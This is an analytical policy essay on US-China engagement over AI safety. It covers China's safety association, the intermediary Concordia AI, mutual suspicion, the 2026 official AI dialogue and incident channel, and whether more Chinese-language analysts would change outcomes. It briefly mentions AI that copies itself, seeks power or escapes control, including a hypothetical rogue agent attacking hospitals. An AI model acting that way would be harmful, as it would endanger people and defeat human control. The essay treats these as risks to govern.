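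The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues suggest that this emphasises safety to foreigners and development at home. Someone who reads only English would miss the difference.

Singer and colleagues think the group may be influencing China's leaders. They cite a speech by Xi and an April 2025 study session of the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body. The session's official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor AI, warn of danger and respond to emergencies. They infer the influence from timing and wording, and have no record of an official taking the group's advice.

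CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that a framework issued under the cyberspace regulator's guidance in September 2024, five months before the association's launch, already considered AI that acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. Either some of the same experts had already reached the regulator, or officials got the idea elsewhere. In both cases, officials did not need the association to consider these risks. Singer and colleagues expect its effect to come mainly through the greater influence of its members.

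Singer and colleagues also see limits to the association, which apparently had no staff or budget of its own in 2025, whereas Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. Its relationship to the government was unclear, although they wrote in AI Frontiers that an official from China's economic planning commission had publicly confirmed the government's backing. They think the government supported the association mainly to take part in international discussions, while its priority at home was economic growth.

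The association's early record on company behaviour was mixed. Seventeen Chinese companies had signed safety commitments with an industry body in December 2024. When the association promoted a slightly expanded version in July 2025, DeepSeek, one of the most important original signatories, was absent. In May 2026 Chinese regulators named "operational loss of control" as a security risk for AI agents, and officials have begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for them. CNA's account does not indicate whether the association contributed to either step.

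Foreigners influenced the association's creation by supplying the example of the institutes, the statements that Chinese scientists signed and the meetings where the two groups got to know each other. But the experts who won support in Beijing already had careers there, and a foreign organisation could not have hired someone to win that support.

### Concordia AI as an intermediary

Most foreign organisations cannot approach Fu or Yao directly. An intermediary such as Concordia AI can help because it knows what each side wants and can put one side's ideas into the other's terms.

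Its founder, Brian Tse, described his career in *Chinese AI*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview. He began at a Tsinghua deep-learning hardware venture, then became a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, where Jeffrey Ding started his newsletter. Around 2019 he advised OpenAI on how to release early language models such as GPT-2. After returning to Beijing, he helped BAAI write one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution. Probably few people have worked with both OpenAI and BAAI while each was deciding how to discuss AI risk.

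Besides its work for foreign audiences, Concordia AI sits on committees that write national standards, advises government bodies and helps Chinese companies develop safety practices, according to Tse. It worked with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, to write a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. This work gives it knowledge and contacts that make its explanations to foreigners more useful.

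An intermediary needs to be credible to both sides. Foreigners may wonder how freely Concordia AI can criticise the Chinese officials it advises, and those officials may wonder about its founder's history in Oxford and Silicon Valley. One reason to believe Concordia AI is that it publishes unwelcome facts about Chinese companies even though it wants them to work with it. For example, it found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported the results of safety evaluations between June 2025 and May 2026.

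Foreign journalists rely heavily on such findings. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026), a Bloomberg Opinion column, uses the same figure, as does NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*. This suggests that Concordia AI is credible abroad, but it also means a mistake by one small organisation could spread widely. The podcast's host had never been to China when he interviewed Tse. He concluded that Tse's evidence should make Americans doubt that China was in a reckless race, but added that one conversation could not settle the matter.

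Concordia AI can explain a Chinese standard, introduce two experts to each other, and improve the estimate of p, but it cannot guarantee that either government will keep an agreement.

### The suspicion that safety means holding China back

Tse told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks of AI but differ over how to frame and rank them. The public argument in September 2026 was much harsher. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on American AI companies to slow development, and other company heads supported him. Two Chinese state newspapers responded with accusations: China Daily called this a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and the Global Times accused Anthropic of using a "Cold War playbook".

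State newspapers have reasons to exaggerate, so these editorials may not show what officials privately think. But some people who take AI risk seriously reacted similarly. Amodei had written in the Financial Times that democracies should keep their lead over authoritarian countries while slowing down, partly by refusing to sell China powerful chips. Sarah Sun, founder of a Shanghai-based AI safety community, said such language makes warnings about AI look more like an excuse to contain China, according to UDN's *紐時：中國對AI末日論存疑 認為是發展國家的強大力量*, a Taiwanese summary of a New York Times report.

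Better translation would not necessarily increase trust. Duff found that one Chinese version of an earlier Amodei essay left out the paragraph that singles out the Communist Party as a threat. A reader of the full text would have had more reason to be suspicious of Amodei.

Closer contact does not reliably build trust either. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, argues that the Chinese technologists in closest contact with American AI researchers are starting to see them as anti-Chinese. Her main example is a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, who wrote that Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang finds the comparison abhorrent, but reports that online comments from Chinese technology communities overwhelmingly supported Liu. Viral posts attract angry people, so the comments do not measure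 the average opinion of Chinese engineers, but they are still evidence against assuming that more contact brings more trust.

Zhang thinks many Chinese observers misjudge Amodei's motives. At a machine learning conference in Seoul, she explained to a Chinese attendee that Amodei wants democracies to dominate AI because he believes democracy is better and that AI will bring enormous power. The man found this too simple to believe, though he had worked around AI for years and travelled widely. She writes that political analysts in Beijing read the same American blogs and papers as people in Washington, but look for commercial motives and a coordinated plot.

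Correcting the mistaken belief that Amodei's warnings about AI are marketing might make him more credible to Chinese officials but less trusted. An official who holds that belief can ignore the warnings. An official who accepts that Amodei means what he says should take both the warnings and the plan to keep China behind more seriously.

Some Chinese scepticism may also come from confidence in the state's power to stop a rogue AI. The New York Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to one by switching it off, shutting down the internet and arresting those responsible. A government that has locked down entire cities may find it hard to imagine a computer program it could not stop. Yet Chinese regulators have been planning for a loss of control since 2024, so this confidence cannot fully explain the scepticism.

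Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, writes in *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that she thinks China takes the risks seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem. If so, foreigners who bring more evidence that AI is dangerous will be arguing for something that many officials already accept, and they will still need to explain why the remedy should leave China behind.

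Beijing has indicated what might reassure it. In August 2026, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said the United States must prove that its companies follow the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before substantive talks could begin. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the account also wanted all participants to decide jointly where genuine security threats end and technological competition begins. These conditions may be an opening bid, but they resemble a request for a credible signal of good intent, because an American government that wanted only to restrain China would be reluctant to impose equal rules on its own companies.

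Thorbecke considers trust unrealistic and proposes "mutual visibility", in which each side can see what the other fears and what it is doing about it. In the model, this would reduce the loss from misplaced cooperation. But China's handling of COVID-19 suggests, according to Schaefer's podcast, that it might shut others out after a major AI incident and not share what happened. Even so, the two governments agreed in late September to set up a channel for AI incidents, less than two weeks after the hostile editorials. Neither government needed much trust to agree to this, because it would lose little if the other side never used the channel.

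### Whether a foreign hire could remove the suspicion

Probably no foreign hire could remove Chinese suspicion about what the United States will do. The suspicion is partly an accurate reading of American policy, and an employee of a think tank or charity cannot lift a sanction or withdraw another person's published opinion. A famous American's standing would get him more attention in Beijing, but it probably wouldn't remove the suspicion, which is about his country's actions.

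A good hire could address the parts of Chinese suspicion that rest on misunderstanding. She could explain that American companies and officials often disagree, which makes a single coordinated plot less likely, and that Chinese scientists were worried about catastrophic AI risks before Washington began its broad restrictions on chip sales in 2022. A Chinese reader might believe this more readily from someone who quotes those scientists directly.

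She could also stop her employer from making matters worse. Sun's reaction shows how a sentence that combines a proposal for joint safety rules with a hope that America stays ahead can sound in Shanghai, even though it may seem harmless in Washington. An analyst who follows Chinese commentary could catch this on her own. Someone with trusted Chinese colleagues could ask them to read the draft, and they might find problems that published commentary wouldn't reveal.

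Citizenship and employer matter too. A Singaporean at a university would probably attract less suspicion than an American who had just left an AI company, even with the same proposal. Neither could match the credibility of a Chinese insider with a record of defending China's interests. When Fu announced the new association, she called for cooperation on catastrophic risks, but she also defended China's open-source models against warnings from Yoshua Bengio, who co-convenes the scientists' dialogues with Yao. Her disagreement with a leading Western scientist probably makes it harder for critics in Beijing to dismiss her as promoting foreign ideas. A foreign organisation that publicly claimed her as an ally might weaken that advantage.

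The threshold also affects what a hire is worth. Suppose an excellent hire raises Chinese officials' estimate of p from 0.45 to 0.55. If cooperation requires a p of 0.8, they will still refuse. If verification has already lowered the requirement to 0.5, the same increase would change their decision.

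## Whether political decisions matter more than either

A third answer is that politics limits engagement more than a lack of language skills or relationships does. A good hire can make a proposal more believable in Beijing but can't make the two governments meet. The argument from political will is that governments talk about AI when their leaders want them to. The argument from bureaucratic capacity is that leaders can order talks, but the agencies that conduct them lack the expertise or authority to produce anything lasting.

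### From Geneva to Washington

The official talks in Geneva in May 2024 took place because Biden and Xi had agreed to them six months earlier, possibly with some prompting from Track 2 participants. According to Asia Society, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American side. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. On a Brookings podcast, Ryan Hass blamed the "shambolic" meeting on poor preparation.

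Despite this poor start, the two presidents reached their agreement on nuclear weapons in Lima that November. But the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

Trump and Xi revived the idea when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington initially issued no matching statement. According to Concordia AI, however, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements. He said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could start within four to eight weeks, which would have been by about 10 July.

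The talks began in September. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, who also runs China's trade negotiations with the United States, led them. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported the talks on September 21 as part of trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling them the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism.

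Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the results the White House published on 25 September. The dialogue would meet again by November, and the governments would create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

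Hass had predicted something like this on 1 July. He argued that the presidents would not have announced a dialogue in May, knowing they would meet again in September, unless they expected some progress by then. The trade teams missed Bessent's original timetable but held the dialogue just before the summit. This suggests the summit put more pressure on officials than the timetable did.

### The agreement that Bessent reported

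On 10 November, Bessent described the US government's plans in a speech in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He also confirmed that they had agreed to alert each other directly about serious incidents.

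Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. His explanation, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), leaves the scope of the agreement unclear. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", but later spoke only of launching a "major military operation". The narrower rule might allow a drone to choose its own targets once a general had approved the attack, while the broader rule would not.

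No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to the US government broadcaster VOA. In the Chinese account, which Global Times (2026) carried, Xi called for cooperation against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account did not mention limits on military systems. It also asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or only approve the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

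Trump also described an agreement. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, an Epoch Times report, says that Trump told reporters on the same day that the two leaders would implement "joint guardrails". That phrase is too vague to confirm the military rule. The 2024 nuclear understanding had a firmer basis, because the White House included it in a published account of the Lima meeting.

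Having more people who read Chinese could not have settled what the presidents meant in Shenzhen, because there was no agreed text. They could have noticed that the Chinese account lacks a military rule, but the English version lacks one too.

The meeting also didn't interrupt the competition over technology. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but Xi still received Trump. In the CNBC interview, Bessent defended the restrictions and called Chinese AI models "dangerous". He saw no conflict between competing over AI and keeping humans in charge of major military operations.

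The next round of the AI dialogue was due soon afterwards, on 27 November according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, which also reported that the two teams had discussed the agenda and participants online and in person. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. It is not clear whether the round took place as planned.

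### Testing the argument from political will

Official channels opened in 2026 without any known increase in the number of outsiders who read Chinese or in trust between the two states. This is evidence against both language skill and trust as explanations of when governments talk.

The suspension of talks is better evidence than their opening, because talks can stop too quickly for a change in language skill or relationships to be the cause. Kimmel recalls that China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. He adds that China's relations with the United States suffered major setbacks after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese jet. The diplomats involved presumably knew as much Chinese, and as many of their counterparts,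 after each crisis as before, but political leaders had changed what they were allowed to do.

This evidence should be treated with caution because nobody has counted the people who read Chinese AI policy. Translation software also improved greatly between 2024 and 2026, so the capacity to read these documents may have grown even if the number of readers did not. That growth is unlikely to have led Trump and Xi to start a dialogue, though, since both leaders have always had interpreters and translators.

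A change in trust is harder to rule out. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes growing contact between the two militaries, including a November meeting in Washington on crisis communications and another in Shanghai on avoiding unsafe encounters at sea. On 1 December the Pentagon's top policy official, Elbridge Colby, said he thought the Chinese understood that Washington was not trying to strangle them. But that same evening, according to UDN's *美政府示警大陸投資風險*, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of years of "malicious" suppression and said that measures including the new limits on chips and overseas computing went against the consensus between the two leaders. More contact is therefore weak evidence of more trust, and it may have resulted from the presidents' decision to improve relations.

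The argument from political will can also become circular. If the only evidence that leaders wanted talks is that talks took place, political will doesn't explain them. Hass's prediction avoids this problem because he inferred the presidents' intentions from their May announcement, before the September talks. But it is only one successful prediction, and other commentators may have made predictions that failed.

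Experts can influence what leaders want. On 13 May, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Chinese state think tank, published an essay citing Anthropic's Mythos model and the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment, as evidence that AI risks were growing. If officials on both sides had come to fear uncontrolled AI more, they would have needed less trust to begin talking. Someone still had to explain the danger to them, and translators, scientists and intermediaries may all have helped.

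The incident channel may be an example of such influence. On 12 May, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua proposed "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents", and two days later Cai Cuihong of Fudan made a similar proposal. Both wrote around the time of the Beijing summit, four months before the governments agreed to create the channel. Xiao had also spent years in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. But there is no public record that either proposal reached the negotiators, and hotlines are a familiar diplomatic tool that officials could easily have thought of themselves.

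Suppose the value of official talks is W × g(R, A), where R is reading capacity, A is access, and g is the value that they add once talks take place. W is 1 if both leaders want talks and 0 if either does not. Another reader then adds

W × (g(R + 1, A) − g(R, A))

to the value of the talks. While W is 0, she adds nothing to them. Once W is 1, she may add a great deal, for example by spotting that the two sides define an "incident" differently. If there is an even chance that the leaders will want talks, her expected contribution is half what it would be if talks were certain. The dates in 2024 and 2026 are evidence about W. They do not show how much readers or intermediaries affected the agenda or the quality of the talks.

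Even when W is 1, leaders may want talks for reasons unrelated to safety. Kimmel suggests that either side might want something positive to announce after a difficult summit, or might use long negotiations to put off binding rules. An agreement can also be too vague to enforce. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to hack trade secrets with the intent of helping their own companies, but neither trusted the other to judge intent, and the promise did not last. The agreement that Bessent described in Shenzhen has a similar weakness, since nobody has defined a "major" operation.

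### "A channel rather than a process"

Asia Society argues that little may follow from leaders' agreement to talk because their endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can test models, agree on thresholds for danger, coordinate with one another and carry out decisions. A channel lets governments contact each other, whereas a process gives particular officials a shared agenda, regular work and the power to act on the results. Asia Society also considers mistrust and strategic competition fundamental obstacles.

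Its central idea is an "expertise-authority gap", in which the bodies that know most about testing advanced AI have little power. The table arranges the main institutions by the five functions that Asia Society thinks a government needs to combine.

| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); the nuclear security agency, for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other research institutions |
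| National security | National Security Agency; other cyber and intelligence agencies | Ministries of state security and public security; the military |
| Industrial policy | Commerce Department | Industry ministry; economic planning commission |
| Diplomacy | State Department; Treasury, which leads the current talks | Foreign ministry; commerce ministry |
| Top-level decisions | President | Xi and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee |

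CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, has more expertise in testing advanced models than any other part of the US government, but it cannot stop a company from releasing one. Its political position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head four days after he started, because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its model evaluations while the government implemented a new executive order on AI.

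The order may make cooperation with China harder. It encourages companies to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most advanced models before release, so that national security agencies can test them, mainly for their ability to carry out cyber attacks. Participation is voluntary and the test is classified. Bessent promised in November to exchange best practices for testing models, but part of America's own method is secret.

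China has similar problems. The foreign ministry represents the country in international talks but lacks the technical staff, rank and budget to direct the other ministries, and relies heavily on outside experts, such as those at Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua. The cyberspace regulator can require companies to assess the safety of chatbots, but it is mainly concerned with controlling information. CnAISDA, the Chinese safety association, does not test models itself, although some of its members do. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Entity List, which would make its participation in official talks awkward.

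If an AI agent run by a Chinese company escaped its controls and started attacking American hospitals, the company would have to notice and tell a ministry. The ministry would have to recognise how serious the problem was and get permission to warn Washington. Whoever received the warning would then have to find someone who could check it and someone else with the authority to respond. If any of these people are missing, or do not know that the job is theirs, the incident channel may be useless even if both presidents want it to work.

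This diagnosis only partly fits the talks so far. Bessent and He have access to their leaders, so the new dialogue probably has more authority than the Geneva talks did. Neither man's office specialises in testing AI, and Asia Society warns that Bessent's small staff will struggle to coordinate all the agencies that want to take part. But either man could bring technical specialists, so choosing them to lead the talks does not mean the delegations lack expertise.

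Accounts of the Geneva talks also conflict. Asia Society blames the earlier channel's collapse mainly on generalist diplomats who lacked technical capacity and authority, but Carnegie reported that the American side brought technical experts. Both could be right if the experts attended but did not lead the talks. Trump may also have had little interest in continuing his predecessor's dialogue, however well it was staffed.

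The same doubt applies to other apparent failures of coordination. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, issued its chip restrictions just before Treasury's negotiator went to Shenzhen. The two agencies may have been working against each other, as Bessent had publicly disagreed with the commerce secretary about chips, but the restrictions may equally have been deliberate pressure before a summit. Bessent said officials were all committed to following Trump's instructions.

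A memorandum on preventing military accidents is another mixed case. The two armed forces already have working groups and experienced officers, yet The Korea Times reports that differing views within the US administration have slowed the memorandum. More staff would not resolve that policy disagreement, but a president could if he cared enough to choose a side.

Trade talks show what a more specialised arrangement might look like. According to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*, a US-China working group on agriculture first met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November. Its members discussed market access and the rules for farm products, which existing agencies already handle. Although they announced no specific agreements and no date for another meeting, they had a defined subject and responsible counterparts. By contrast, the two governments have yet to say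 which agencies would handle an AI incident.

Leaders can produce some results without much help from their agencies, as when they affirmed human control of nuclear weapons six months after the failed Geneva talks. But an incident channel needs staff at both ends, and an exchange of testing methods needs people who understand the tests and have permission to discuss them.

### The skills this diagnosis requires

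If capacity is the main limit, the most useful people are those who can connect technical expertise with government authority, such as a model evaluator who can explain test results to a Treasury official in ten minutes, or an experienced civil servant who knows which agency can approve a reply to Beijing. Much of the senior leadership of American agencies changes with each new administration, so it also helps to have officials who stay long enough to remember what the Chinese side rejected in earlier talks.

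Preparing for talks takes another kind of skill. Hass wants diplomats to agree on the agenda and expectations before delegations meet. Kimmel recommends starting with a working group on one or two topics, exchanging information that each side loses little by sharing, and trying more technical cooperation later. For the incident channel, someone could draft a list of events that should trigger a call and the facts each side would provide.

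Subject specialists would also be important. Asia Society thinks chemical, biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest topics for starting technical exchanges, because neither government wants dangerous knowledge to spread. The US nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024, so the US already has some of the specialists it would need. On military AI, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are too few concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or prolong a war. Officers and engineers could write such scenarios, and negotiators could use them to work out which decisions must be left to humans.

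Not everyone in these jobs needs to read Chinese, but some of the jobs would be difficult without it. An American who wants to know whether a commerce ministry official can speak for the cyberspace regulator has to follow Chinese appointments, regulations and institutional rivalries. Asia Society devotes an appendix to officials who may never meet an American negotiator but could determine what their Chinese counterparts are allowed to offer. Analysts can learn some of this from published Chinese sources, and people with good contacts can ask who is really in charge.

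Relationships can also supply some of the missing expertise. Asia Society says Chinese scientists such as Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi have no formal authority to negotiate, but are among the people most likely to provide the technical knowledge and working-level trust that official talks need. It also says American officials, including those at CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community. An intermediary could introduce the two groups, but officials would still need permission to take part.

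## Whether more Chinese-language analysts would change outcomes

A Chinese-language analyst could compile much of Asia Society's appendix on influential Chinese officials without leaving her desk. Whether a foundation should pay for more such work depends on what happens after she publishes it. The case for paying has four premises:

1. More analysts would produce more accurate accounts of China.
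2. People who make decisions would read those accounts.
3. Some of those people would decide differently.
4. Their new decisions would reduce the risks from AI.

All four conditions have to hold. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a new analyst improves what outsiders know, a 50% chance that a decision-maker then reads her work, and a 20% chance that the reader decides differently. The chance of a changed decision is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 9%. If 70% of changed decisions reduce risk and 30% increase it by the same amount, the expected benefit equals that of a 3.6% chance of one good decision. These numbers are illustrative, and even 3.6% could be worth paying for if the decision matters enough. But raising the first probability to 100% would increase the expected benefit by only a ninth, while doubling the chance that a reader decides differently would double it.

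### More accurate accounts of Chinese policy

An analyst can add a great deal to a translation. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) examined three regulations, one of them still a draft, on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and chatbots. He broke each into its terms, concepts and requirements, and looked for their origins. He traced the term "algorithmic recommendation" to a Communist Party backlash in 2017 against ByteDance, whose apps let software choose the news people saw. The rules protecting workers from algorithmic scheduling came from academics and journalists who had documented the hardships of food delivery workers. The technology company Tencent promoted "deep synthesis" as a bland substitute for "deepfakes", and regulators adopted it.

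Sheehan concluded that Chinese AI rules pass through a "policy funnel" with four layers: events that create a need for a rule; the ideology of Xi and the party; public debate among scholars, companies and journalists; and the ministries that write the text. He found no sign that Xi had managed AI rules closely, though many outsiders assume that Xi makes every important decision. A foreigner who wants to anticipate a rule should therefore read scholars and state think tanks as well as speeches.

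Later events give this account some support. The draft chatbot rules required training data and output to be "true and accurate", a standard Sheehan thought might be impossible to meet. He reported a lively Chinese debate about the draft, and the government soon issued a much less restrictive version, as one would expect if scholars and companies have some influence. His forecast of a comprehensive national AI law in the years ahead is still unresolved, since Concordia AI was still covering experts' drafts of AI laws in October 2026.

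Concordia AI's reports address a cruder error, the claim that China ignores AI safety. Its founder, Brian Tse, told Carnegie Council he had expected its first survey of the field, released in October 2023, to be about 50 pages long, but it came to more than 150. According to his colleague Kwan Yee Ng, the survey found that leading Chinese experts voiced many more concerns about the most advanced models than the public did, and that Chinese companies were more passive than Western ones about self-regulation. In a May 2024 update, Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced models, a substantial portion of them from 11 research groups.

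This refutes the claim that China ignores the subject, but it doesn't show that China gives extreme risks high priority. Tse's 2025 Time article, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, notes that regulators had removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market. The figure doesn't show which risks the regulators had in mind, and *anquan* can refer to political content as well as to loss of control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term.

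People who work from Chinese sources also disagree with one another. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading AI developers in both countries. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) objects that the party's political goals constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. More analysts might not settle this dispute, because it is about how much freedom Chinese experts have to act on what they write.

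A more practical objection is that another analyst would add less than the earlier ones did. Sheehan noted in 2023 that translations and analyses of Chinese technology policy often appeared within days, while mainstream discussion had largely ignored the subject ten years earlier. All but one of the AI policy documents in his table had at least a partial English translation. Some Chinese experts also write in English. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua made her case for official AI talks in the American magazine Foreign Policy, and her centre, CISS, then published a Chinese translation in September 2026.

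Gaps remain. Four months after China's AI safety association launched, the Carnegie Endowment noted that there was little public information about it.

### A comparison in both languages

For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in the original languages to develop advice for negotiators. The documents included regulations, standards, company white papers and technical reports on new models. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side told its own people. Some of the Chinese documents came from Concordia AI's 2023 report. Jeffrey Ding, the translator behind ChinAI, was one of the researchers.

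The team went through each document line by line and labelled passages by the risk or governance method they discussed, which produced 430 quotations. Two researchers then independently judged how far the countries agreed on each subject. Where their judgments differed, they resolved the difference by discussion.

| Agreement | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users' lack of information about AI systems; unreliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
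| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; systems that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The agreement is strongest on fairly uncontroversial subjects. The researchers had to read beyond the headings to compare how the documents treat dangerous capabilities, which matter most for catastrophic risk. Both countries' documents mention chemical threats, but the Chinese think tank CAICT tested models for hazardous chemicals under "content security", grouped with gambling and pornography. President Biden's executive order on AI instead focused on how much an AI system would help someone build a weapon, beyond what they could already find on the internet.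 Negotiators from the two countries could therefore agree to "test for chemical risks" and then run different tests.

The method has weaknesses. Siddiqui and colleagues did not calculate how often different readers would label the same passage the same way. Executive agencies supplied 161 of the 189 American quotations, and many of those came from Biden's order, which Trump has since rescinded. The researchers also acknowledge that the topics two countries agree on are not necessarily the ones they most need to discuss.

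### Who uses the work

Tse gives the most direct account of an attempt to influence a decision. In the summer of 2023, British experts and officials were debating whether to invite China to the summit at Bletchley Park. Concordia AI argued publicly for including China. China attended and signed the declaration, and Tse was there too. This is consistent with influence but does not prove it, and Tse does not name an official whom Concordia AI persuaded. The long report came out in October, after the debate, so only Concordia AI's earlier arguments could have affected it.

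Congressional testimony provides a clearer record. Kyle Chan's written testimony to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party in April 2026 cites research by Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang, but that research is about whether leading Chinese AI scientists have stayed in the United States, not about safety. Testimony and official documents show no comparably clear use of Sheehan's account of how China makes AI rules. Officials seldom cite what they read, so this is only weak evidence that they ignored it.

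Analysts who know Chinese sources have also contributed to international assessments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Ng and Singer among its contributors, so they had a chance to correct a document written for governments. The report doesn't show which passages they changed or whether any government acted on those changes.

In the best-documented example of specialists using each other's work, Siddiqui and colleagues took documents from Concordia AI's 2023 report, and Jay Kimmel, the former diplomat who polled experts on topics for US-China talks, took some of his topics from Siddiqui and colleagues. Kimmel published his results shortly before the September 2026 summit. But these people belong to a small community. Tse and Ding both worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI, two of Siddiqui's co-authors worked there, and Kimmel did his research as a fellow there. The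 example is therefore good evidence that specialists read one another's work, but much weaker evidence that ministers read it.

Some politicians know about Chinese policy but use it for other purposes. When Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced plans to regulate AI in 2023, he called China's rules a "wake up call" and warned against letting a rival write the rules for everyone. Sheehan's research suggested that China's main aims were domestic and that it regarded global leadership in regulation as a "nice-to-have". This more accurate account was available within months, but it would have been less useful to a senator who wanted to create urgency.

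### Whether readers decide differently

In 2025 Siddiqui and colleagues recommended that official US-China talks cover how to evaluate dangerous capabilities and how to keep advanced AI from non-state actors. The Oxford publication *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* gives the same advice, but it comes from the same project, so it is not independent support. A year later, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the new talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and in November he expected an exchange of best practices for testing.

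The match is encouraging, but there is no public record that Bessent's team used the study. American officials have worried about terrorists for decades, and a large improvement in AI's ability to attack computers had given them another reason to think of non-state actors. The study's other recommendations, including discussing technical standards for reliability and inviting Chinese companies to join an industry group that labels AI-generated content, have had no visible effect on the talks. A negotiator's memo or a draft agenda that cited the study would be much stronger evidence of its influence.

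More accurate information may also fail to change a decision when the dispute is about intentions. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, McGuire predicts that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith and recommends narrow talks backed by maximum pressure on export controls. Better translations of Chinese safety standards would not refute this prediction, since a government can write sincere rules for its own companies and still bargain in bad faith abroad.

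In *Lost in translation: why the West keeps misreading China*, the historian Stefan Messingschlager argues more broadly against relying on language skill. Britain's Foreign Office, he writes, has more diplomats with Mandarin certificates than it had French speakers a generation ago, and the US State Department's "China House" brings together more than sixty analysts. Yet Western governments underestimated the mass internment in Xinjiang, misjudged Beijing's resolve over Hong Kong and were slow to notice its drive to make its own chips, although Chinese sources contained signs of all three. He blames tight deadlines, careers that discourage dissent, and security rules that prevent analysts from comparing what they know.

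If he is right, an extra analyst inside a ministry could read everything correctly without changing the outcome. But his article is an opinion piece that asserts the three examples without citing the Chinese sources, so a reader can't check how clear the signals were at the time, and warnings usually look clearer afterwards. He also doesn't separate misreading from inaction, since a government may understand what Beijing intends and decide that responding isn't worth it.

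Messingschlager does not conclude that governments should stop paying for expertise on China. He distinguishes competence, which he defines as data plus language, from expertise, which adds context and judgement, and he wants outside scholars to challenge officials in confidential sessions every quarter. That supports funding independent analysts, provided that somebody in government has agreed to listen to them. (As a historian who advises German institutions on China, he would belong to the group that his proposal favours.)

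### Whether different decisions would be safer

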